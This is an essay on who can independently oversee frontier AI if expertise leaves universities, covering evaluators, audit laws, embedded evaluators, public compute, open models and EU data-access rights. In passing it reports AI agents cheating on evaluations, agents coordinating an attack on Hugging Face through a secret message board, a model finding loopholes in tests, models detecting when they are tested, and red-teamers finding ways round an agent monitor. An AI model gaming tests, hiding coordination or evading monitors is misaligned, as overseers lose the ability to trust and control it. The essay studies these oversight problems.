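The researchers who graded the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, so ordinary reviewers might have been less sure of their judgements. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Careful checking takes scarce experts days, while agents can produce work much faster. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues proposed 1,601 methods, far more than a person could rerun. If AI makes evaluations easier to produce, a regulator may need more people who can judge them.

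Chen and colleagues had Claude do most of the checking. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 approved each method's code before it ran, and another reviewed suspicious records afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it had copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from confirmed cheating. But the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating Claude detected, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to win could be better at hiding its cheating.

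A second check adds little if it misses the same things as the first. Suppose a reviewer misses ten of every 100 errors. An equally good, unrelated reviewer would catch about nine of those ten, but a copy that misses the same errors would catch none. Two copies of Claude probably fall in between, so a regulator can't assume their agreement amounts to two independent opinions.

The problem is worse when a regulator uses a company's AI to judge that company's claims. Even if the company is honest, its model could miss kinds of failure in its successor that its training had left it unable to recognise. The company could also change or withdraw the tool during an investigation, and might be able to tell from the regulator's questions what the regulator suspected.

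A rival company's model would have different weaknesses, though the rival would have its own interest in the result. An open model that the regulator runs on its own computers avoids both problems, but it may be less capable. The regulator should first test whichever tool it chooses on a mixture of sound evaluations and ones with known flaws, to learn how many flaws the tool catches and how often it rejects good work. The people who write those evaluations must be able to find the flaws without the tool.

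## Whether the expertise could be kept outside universities

People who can find such flaws don't have to work at a university. The third premise is that most independent experts train and work in universities, and the fifth is that nothing is replacing the experts universities lose. Both premises would be weaker if government institutes, non-profit groups, audit firms or the companies' own safety teams could do the same work. Some of these bodies already do part of it, and in 2026 governments and companies gave them more to do.

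### New work for independent experts

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the officials who enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. The panel can also issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. The European Commission appointed 60 experts to two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Candidates needed to know about general-purpose AI models, their effects or a related field such as model evaluation, according to its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Each member state supplies at least one expert and no country supplies more than three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the Commission couldn't simply choose the 60 strongest candidates.

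Panel members may not work for a provider of these models, or have a contract with one, during their term, and they must declare their interests publicly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. A member could presumably still join an AI company as soon as the term ended.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from 2028 each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its internal controls and its compliance with the law. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, it may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its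 fee, which can't depend on the result. But the developer still pays the auditor, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials may be unable to tell a careful audit from a poor one.

California's governor signed two bills in September 2026. One sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. A June version of the register bill barred auditors from negotiating for a job with a company, but only while they were auditing it, according to CalMatters. MLex (2026) describes the laws as a first step towards future audit requirements, so California has not yet obliged any developer to hire an auditor.

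None of this needs many people. If ten developers each needed a team of ten auditors, that would be 100 people. But the Illinois law relies on there being auditors by 2028 who understand both frontier models and compliance, and few people have had reason to learn both.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal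 was justified.

Anthropic says outside evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's definition of independence covers money and operations, but apparently not whether an evaluator hopes to work for the company.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares them with two of Anthropic's arrangements.

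| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The section of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
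| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but these terms fall well short of that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI must often approve the members of the research teams. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Thezvi still welcomes the agreements because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign.

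OpenAI has also promised its evaluators some source code, training data and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Few academics have seen any of these. In December 2026 the work was still at an early stage, and Apollo's team of six was due to stay for four months.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. Taxpayers fund both, and both have voluntary agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, the staff combined them with a way of misleading the agent, and the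 attack succeeded about half the time.

OpenAI credits the finding to the team's combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents. A specialist in only one of these fields might have stopped when the flaws looked harmless. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but the finding does not make its product look good.

The American institute has already survived a change of president. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI agreed to give it early access to its next model, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. In 2025 the American and British governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The testing continued, but a researcher who wants to spend 20 years on one question can't count on governments staying interested in it.

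Voluntary access also does not ensure that anyone can investigate when something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. The EU's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over frontier AI in August 2026, according to Founders Pledge, which advises donors. But the office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI, so a regulator with legal powers can still need outside expertise.

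### METR, Redwood and Apollo

METR lists 25 technical staff on its website. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors, the UK AI Security Institute and the contract from the AI Office. It refuses funding from AI companies, though it gets a significant amount of free access to their models. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's list of updates.

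*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* shows that METR once had only informal arrangements with companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026. This went further than any voluntary outside audit that Casper and colleagues knew of in January 2024.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what such groups can do. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, to examine what its agents had done in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the two groups published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had used a secret message board to carry out the attack. Three researchers did the work, with six days on site, according to Mother Jones.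 They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. If he is right, the investigators studied one incident closely but could not look for a pattern across all 80.

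Small teams have also found weaknesses in companies' safeguards. One person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI has a similar purpose. It will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether the models have tried to, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

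These groups depend on donors much as institutes depend on ministers. METR has many donors, so losing any one of them is less serious. But its stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, so it has less reason to study whether AI lowers wages or gives poor legal advice.

### Audit firms

Anthropic has also hired Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Faculty doesn't appear to meet. Faculty does have financial backing, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI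 safety over five years.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, audited Google's Gemini without payment, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of several companies' models. Unpaid audits avoid one conflict of interest, but it is hard to see who would provide them for every large developer every year.

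Accountancy suggests that firms could train their own AI auditors. Junior accountants learn much of the job under supervision and take professional examinations, and the profession isn't thought to depend on professors. But accountants have agreed standards to learn. Illinois will require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes AI companies and outside evaluators as saying that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. Firms can teach staff to check whether a developer followed its own procedures, but there is not yet a settled way of establishing that a model is safe for them to teach.

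### The companies' own safety teams

Company safety teams have the best access and probably more money than all the non-profits together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models and published the results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found some worrying behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when people tried to misuse them, and that OpenAI found Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards.

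Testing by a rival is more useful than a company testing itself, because a rival has a reason to look for faults. But each company knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models, which might have made both more polite. Both would also prefer the public to think that companies can check one another without a regulator.

Managers can close a safety team at any time. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said it hadn't received the compute OpenAI had promised. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator's interviews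 will be less useful if employees are afraid to speak.

### How the alternatives compare

The table sets these bodies beside universities. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| | Finding problems | Publishing freely | Lasting through a change of government or funder | Training successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Strong when companies cooperate | Officials can hold findings back | Exposed to new priorities | On the job |
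| Non-profit evaluators | Strong, but companies set the scope | Varies with each agreement | Exposed to donors | On the job and through fellowships |
| Audit firms | Suited to compliance, less proven on models | Limited by the client and the law | Secure while the law requires audits | Good once standards exist |
| Company safety teams | Best access | Employer decides | Exposed to managers | Many people, none independent while there |
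| Universities | Weak on internal models, better on open ones | Strong | Tenure protects professors, but grants can stop | Strong while supervisors remain |

Universities are the weakest of the five at finding problems in unreleased models, and a professor with eight GPUs can't be expected to do METR's work. The advantage of universities is that they train people and let them publish.

Organisations outside universities also recruit people whom universities have trained. Three current and two former members of one research centre sit on the EU's panel, according to the University of Cambridge, and together they make up one in 12 of its experts. One of the former members, Charlotte Stix, has since worked at Apollo Research. This example comes from one university publicising its own success, and it doesn't show what share of evaluators have doctorates.

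Other evaluators come from companies or from other evaluation organizations. METR's technical staff include Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI. Evaluation organizations could, with little effort, publish a list of every evaluator's doctoral university and last three employers, which would settle much of this question.

### Ten years without university AI research

Suppose every university stopped AI research tomorrow, including research on the law and economics of AI, and admitted no doctoral students in these subjects for ten years. Undergraduates could still learn mathematics and programming. METR would still investigate incidents, CAISI would still test products, and companies would still study their own models. Most ministers would probably notice no difference in the first year or two.

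If the expertise moved outside universities, research that no client or donor had asked for would disappear first. A study of how AI affects wages might take five years and find nothing, which makes it unattractive to an evaluator with a report due in four months. Governments would also lose a source of second opinions on the evaluators. METR, Redwood and Apollo know one another's work well, but they share staff, methods and many assumptions, so they may miss the same errors.

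There might never be a shortage of evaluators. Suppose the world has 500 independent evaluators and 15 percent of them leave each year, so the evaluation bodies need 75 replacements a year. The frontier companies employ enough people to supply them easily. The table shows how the share of evaluators from companies would change if companies supplied every replacement, assuming that a fifth of the original 500 came from companies and that people from every background were equally likely to leave.

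| Share of replacements who come from companies | Share of evaluators from companies after ten years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 100% | 84% |

In the last case, the evaluation bodies would be staffed by capable people who had learned at AI developers which problems matter and what counts as a good answer. Some would be fierce critics of their old employers, but almost nobody would have learned to test a developer's claims without first working for one.

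To stay in the middle row, the evaluation bodies would have to train about 38 new people a year themselves. If training took two years, they would have about 75 trainees at any time, and 25 experienced staff could supervise three each. Judging by METR's recent fundraising, they could afford this. But supervision would take up some of the time of one evaluator in 20, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers already struggle to keep pace with new models.

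### Could a government do without universities?

A government could make a strong case for doing without universities. Small teams at non-profits and public institutes have produced some of the most useful outside investigations of frontier AI companies. They have access to unreleased models that academics lack, and they can act within weeks, while an academic paper may take a year to appear. They can also hire people from companies, who know more about current models than most new doctoral graduates. Oversight needs only hundreds of experts, so a well-funded training scheme could replace those whom universities no longer produce. On this view, public money would do more good at CAISI than in a computer science department whose best people will leave anyway.

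I think this is right about investigations. If OpenAI's agents attack another company next month, a regulator should call METR before a professor. Evaluators need companies' permission to examine unreleased models, but so do academics, so this is not a reason to prefer academics.

The case is weaker on training, because a two-year scheme works best when the trainers know what to teach. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood said it is very hard to make test results informative about untested settings. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, as Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios. An apprentice can learn current methods from an evaluator, but solving these problems takes people with time to try new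 methods and abandon most of them.

Some of this research already happens outside universities, including METR's work on time horizons. A government could give a public institute secure long-term funding, let its researchers choose their own questions, and have them supervise students for five years. But this would recreate much of a graduate school, and the institute would still have to recruit its first supervisors from universities or from the companies they were supposed to check.

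## What universities and governments can do

Universities decide what professors earn, how long they can take leave and how they teach. Governments have more influence over research funding, computing power and the right to see companies' data. Most measures address only one loss. A raise, for example, may keep a professor in her department, but it won't let her see how an unreleased model behaves. A new public institute could recruit supervisors from universities only if universities still had some to spare.

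### Pay, credit and intellectual freedom

The most direct way to keep a professor is to match the company's offer, as departments already do when another university tries to hire one of their staff. This can work within weeks, and it might be affordable for a typical researcher, who could earn about 63 percent more outside the university. But universities cannot match the largest offers. Schneier mentions that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years. By comparison, donors gave the University of Wisconsin–Madison $100 million to launch a college of computing and AI, through which it plans to add 50 faculty posts, according to Observer.

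Matching outside offers also rewards professors for collecting them, and colleagues who never look for one fall behind. The studies of departures don't record counter-offers, so they can't show how often professors stay when their university matches an offer.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want universities to raise doctoral stipends and postdocs' salaries and limit the growth of pay for the best-known professors. Matching industry pay at the 99th percentile would cost about $1.5 million a year for one professor. The same money would give 100 doctoral students an extra $15,000 each.

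One argument for capping academics' pay is that science is teamwork. A study of papers from 1900 to 2011 found that larger collaborations had more impact, and another showed that Nobel laureates publish with increasingly large teams. But this evidence is about papers, and a department also needs supervisors. Waldinger found that students in Germany did much worse after their departments lost highly cited professors, so a university that capped the pay of its best supervisors could harm the students it meant to help.

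Sanders and Schneier's argument about whom to pay more is better supported. They explain the often-repeated claim that young, highly cited academics are 100 times more likely to move to industry. The figure is a statistical model's estimate comparing highly cited researchers about five years into their careers with ten-year veterans whose citations are average. People five years into a research career are often postdocs or new assistant professors, to whom an extra $20,000 matters more than to a full professor.

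Universities can also offer freedom to publish. Schneier cites evidence that industry researchers accept salaries roughly 20 percent lower if the employer lets them publish. Suppose a researcher earns $100,000 at a university and could earn $163,000 at a company that forbids publishing. If the 20 percent applied to her, she would accept about $130,000 for a job that let her publish, so this freedom would make up for about half of the $63,000 difference. But companies can allow publication too, and American universities are losing federal funding and facing threats of investigation, which makes their promise of freedom less convincing.

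Sanders and Schneier's least expensive proposal is to give credit towards tenure for advising governments, maintaining free software, explaining research to the public and helping non-profit groups. This could matter a good deal for oversight, because an assistant professor who spends a year helping a regulator test a model may have few papers to show for it. This work is hard to judge, though. A seat on an advisory panel proves little, so reviewers would have to read the advice itself, some of which may be confidential. The change also wouldn't help postdocs who can't find tenure-track jobs.

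### Leave and joint appointments

A leave of absence gives a department some chance of getting a professor back, and a part-time arrangement lets the professor keep teaching. Neither costs the university much money, since the company pays for the time it uses, but students lose the most because the professor has less time for them.

Leading universities have similar limits on outside work. Stanford lets full-time professors consult for 13 days a quarter, or 39 days over the academic year. The University of California, which includes Berkeley, also allows 39 days, and MIT's guideline is about one day a week. A professor who wants to spend half the week at Google DeepMind therefore needs leave or a reduced appointment.

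These limits protect teaching time better than they protect independence. A professor who works for a company 39 days a year can still become financially dependent on it if it pays in shares. Stanford also requires professors to keep their advice to students free of their own commercial interests. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a student who suspects that a supervisor prefers company-related projects may not want to complain.

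Stanford's two-year limit on private-sector leave is a compromise. A one-year limit would halve the time a student goes without a supervisor, but the professor might not see a single model through from early training to release. Any firm limit will also lead some professors to resign when they might have come back a year later. Universities know who took leave over the past 20 years and who returned. Publishing those figures would show whether Joey Gonzalez is right to expect most of his colleagues at AI companies to stay there.

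A university could attach conditions when it approves leave:

- The company may remove trade secrets from the professor's papers but may not block them because of their conclusions.
- The professor discloses any shares on returning, and doesn't assess the former employer while still owning them.
- Every doctoral student has a named second supervisor before the leave begins.

Brad Carson's account of former academics whose employers blocked their policy papers suggests that the first condition would matter. A company could refuse it, and a professor who wanted the job enough could resign from the university. Companies would find the condition harder to refuse if many universities imposed it, because it would then apply to most of the professors they wanted to borrow.

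The salary saved when a professor takes unpaid leave could cover some of the cost of second supervisors. Klyman and colleagues put the average American computer science professor's salary at $113,000, so a two-year absence frees about $226,000. At the same rate of pay, that would fund five experienced people for one day a week each over the two years. Retired professors might be willing to take on this work. The department would still have to find someone to teach the absent professor's courses, which may be why supervising students is so often a lower priority.

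### Public computing power

Researchers who lack computing power have a reason to leave universities, and those who stay can't do as much research. The main American response is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computers, data and models that belong to government agencies, universities and companies. The National Science Foundation launched a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 and says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, with over 25 private-sector partners.

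On 1 September 2026 the foundation announced an operations centre for the resource. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center and receive $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. The money will pay for a single national portal, training, user support and coordination between the organisations that own the machines.

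The $35 million comes to $7 million a year, and it isn't meant for buying chips. Schneier put the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025 and expected it to reach $650 billion in 2026. At the 2026 rate, they would spend $35 million in about half an hour.

A separate $100 million programme will create up to ten state or regional hubs. NSF will pay for coordination, training and new courses, while states, universities, donors and companies pool money for the computers. New York already has a consortium of this kind, Empire AI. Binghamton University, an early member, leads ten projects approved for Empire AI's first supercomputer. Europe has larger public machines. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which AI researchers share with scientists in many other fields. Meta planned to buy more than ten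 times as many chips in 2024.

Ellen Zegura, a senior official at the foundation, said it would be "priced out" of the most powerful computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have access to the next level down, close enough that they can test an idea on a modest machine and then try it on a big one. This seems a reasonable aim for oversight, since examining a finished model takes far less computing than training it.

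Private donors have also provided computing time. Nvidia disclosed in May 2026 that the foundation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, had donated $108.3 million worth to universities and non-profit institutes. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per chip, that would pay for almost 5,000 chips to run for a year. The foundation buys the time from CoreWeave, a cloud company that uses Nvidia's technology and in which Nvidia invested $2 billion in January. Researchers who used the donated time could study OpenAI without depending on the company, but they would have a conflict of interest if they studied whether governments should restrict sales of Nvidia's chips.

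The public programme, NAIRR, has a similar weakness because its private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). Anyone using NAIRR to evaluate an OpenAI model should be able to get computing time and credits from another provider.

The National AI Research Resource's future is also less secure than the new centre suggests, because a programme without its own law is easier to close. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that senators had to reintroduce a bill this year to establish the resource in law. Government Executive describes it as becoming a permanent part of the National Science Foundation's infrastructure, after a pilot that was due to expire in January 2026, but the foundation lost more than 500 staff in 2025.

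The published totals don't show whether computing time keeps researchers in universities. The foundation could find out by comparing applicants who narrowly won an allocation with those who narrowly missed one. It could also reserve some of the time for oversight. Bruch lists AI interpretability, security and trust among the resource's aims, but the new centre also supports the Genesis Mission, a White House plan to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A student who wants to test a chatbot for bias may struggle to compete for time with researchers working on fusion energy and cancer.

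### Models built in the open

A researcher with plenty of chips still needs a model to study, and even companies that publish a model's weights often keep the training data private. Universities have started to build models whose weights and training data are both public.

Sanders and Schneier's example is Apertus, a free language model from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers published the training data and the development process as well as the code and weights. They trained it only on data whose licences allowed this use, and they included local European languages. They aimed to build a model that public bodies and companies could trust, and did not try to compete with frontier AI companies.

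The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. One of Nvidia's H100 chips has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model, and a professor with eight can examine its internal activity while it runs. If the model repeats a false medical claim, she can search the training data for the source without anyone's permission. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access.

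Stanford's Marin project also publishes its experiments, describing them before they run and leaving the records online when they fail. A student who has lost a supervisor can at least read how experienced people decided to abandon an idea, which published papers rarely explain. Marin's developers trained their models with computing time from Google, so even a fully open project may depend on a frontier AI company for its next model.

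The main objection to studying open models such as Apertus is that they are too weak. GPT-5.6 Sol found loopholes in METR's tests that a less capable model might not have found, so a university that studied only Apertus could miss the behaviour that worries regulators most. Open models are better suited to developing methods and training people. An inspector who has found faults planted in Apertus will be more useful when a company lets her into its secure room.

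### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers something closer to a right of access. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, call Article 40 the first legal right for independent researchers to obtain platform data in the public interest. The Act covers online platforms and search engines, and its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

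Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under Article 40(12), a platform must let qualified researchers collect publicly visible data on its site, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), researchers can also request non-public data, such as records of which posts a company removed and why, but a regulator must vet them first. They must belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* They must also disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern "systemic risks" such as harm to elections, public health or children.

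The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides, and for most large platforms that is Ireland. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, and the regulator can later withdraw access from researchers who break the terms, according to Mondaq. The platform doesn't choose the researchers, which is the biggest difference from the programmes AI companies run themselves.

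Researchers' requests for data have been slow to arrive. In September 2025 the Irish regulator published a survey in which 103 researchers said they planned to apply within a year and expected to make a total of 602 requests, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 requests by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after applications opened.

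Accounts differ on whether anyone has obtained non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports that regulators had not yet approved any application for such data, based on his notes from a conference talk on 16 September by Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS. Twelve days before the talk, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using this kind of access to study Google's AI summaries. Even if they are right, successes were very rare in the first year.

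*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes in detail a failed application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a third researcher, all at Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator told them that they had not met five of the seven conditions.

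The researchers hadn't proved that they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They also hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests or about data security. They had treated the application like a request for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure whose outcome somebody could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning, which is easier for a rich university than a poor one.

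The route for public data has been open since 2023, but X has resisted it. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X granted no applications in the first five months and had three people working on them part-time. In May 2024, X accepted 4.7 percent of applications. It steered rejected applicants towards paid access, which cost at least $5,000 a month for the equivalent tier.

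In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Two months later a court in Berlin ordered the company to give public data to Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit studying the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the ruling confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they are based. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise to make access free and stop banning researchers from collecting public data with automated tools. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that this settles the matter, because the Commission disclosed few details and nobody yet knew how X would treat new applicants.

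This history is discouraging, but European researchers were still better placed than researchers in the United States who lost access to Twitter and CrowdTangle and had to accept the loss. The Europeans had a regulator that could impose a fine and a court that could issue an order. Both were slow, and the fine came more than two years after the public-data rule took effect.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must meet the extra duties by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU. Researchers could use Article 40 of the Act to ask how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources, and whether it takes readers away from news sites.

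They may not be able to ask about much else. The classification depends on ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but this is unsettled. The article covers data about a service that people in Europe already use, so it is unlikely to give access to a model's weights and offers no obvious route to an unreleased model.

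A law written for AI could keep the principle but have a regulator vet a university team once, for several years, and then judge only the merits of each new project. At present the first decision alone takes about 16 weeks, and the company may have replaced the model by the end of a study. The Commission has begun to evaluate the Digital Services Act and is taking evidence until 22 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The evaluation will consider which services the law should cover, so universities could use it to ask the Commission to add a category for large AI systems.

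### Money from the companies

Companies often give researchers what the law doesn't yet require. In March 2025 OpenAI set up NextGenAI, a consortium with 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford and Duke, and committed $50 million in grants, computing funds and access to its models. Divided equally, that is about $3.3 million for each institution.

A programme like this can pay for research that would not otherwise happen. One of its first projects was on diagnosing rare diseases in children, and its researchers have little reason to please OpenAI. The conflict arises when a researcher on the same campus wants to study OpenAI. Under the four conditions of independence, the company would control part of her funding and access, and she might worry about upsetting colleagues whose grants were up for renewal. Nobody has measured how such ties affect findings about AI.

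A company can reduce its influence by paying the whole sum at the start and letting someone else choose the projects. But it can still decline to pay again, which a compulsory levy would prevent. If a government collected one dollar for every $10,000 that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were expected to spend on AI in 2026, it would raise $65 million a year, more than the whole of NextGenAI. Companies would object to paying for their own critics, although banks and drug makers already pay fees that support their regulators.

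### Teaching people to judge evidence

The learning trials suggest that students can do good work with AI but understand that work poorly, so universities need some examinations in which students can't use AI. Doctoral students already defend their dissertations in person. A committee could add an hour in which the candidate reads an unfamiliar evaluation with two planted flaws and explains what is wrong with it.

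For undergraduates, the main burden is examiners' time. A 20-minute oral examination for each of 200 students takes about 67 hours, which is a lot for one lecturer but manageable for four. A university could examine students both with and without AI, which would answer the usual objection that a test without it is artificial because graduates will have it at work. A student who finds the flaws only with AI has shown that she can use it, but not that she would notice if it were wrong.

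Replication would teach the same skill over a longer period. In the first year of a doctorate, each student would repeat a published AI evaluation from the original records and try to get the same answer. The student would learn how small choices change a result, and the public would get a second check on claims that often don't get one. This work suits beginners. In 2018 Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University and Facebook, began a challenge in which students, often as coursework, tried to reproduce papers submitted to a leading AI conference. But a student who spends six months confirming somebody else's result may have nothing to publish, and a supervisor with a grant to finish may prefer new experiments. Sanders and Schneier's proposal to reward public work would help if hiring committees counted replications.

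Joint degrees in law and machine learning could supply some of the auditors that Illinois will need by 2028, as well as lawyers who know which questions to ask about an evaluation. A full law degree and a doctorate together can take eight years, so few people will do both. A shorter program would give law students a year in a machine-learning group and engineers a year of law. One year might be enough for a lawyer to start having useful conversations with engineers, though Collins needed much longer with the physicists. Companies would also want to hire these graduates, and universities couldn't prevent them from doing so.

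### Reserved posts and the nuclear precedent

A university that wants independent overseers can also endow permanent posts for them. Bowdoin College is using $50 million from Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings for other programmes and ten AI-related posts in subjects from computer science to philosophy, so each post costs at most $5 million. The University of Chicago hopes to raise nearly $200 million for 20 scholars and the research around them, or about $10 million each. A university invests these one-off sums. If it spends 4 percent a year, $5 million pays $200,000 a year indefinitely.

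At those prices, 100 posts would cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The four companies are expected to spend that much on AI every seven to 14 hours in 2026.

Donors have their own interests. Mark Stevens, for example, sits on Nvidia's board, and he and his wife gave $200 million to the University of Southern California, partly to recruit AI researchers. Even when the gift is complete, a professor hired for oversight research should take no pay or shares from AI companies, and the university should promise not to turn the post into a general AI position when it falls vacant.

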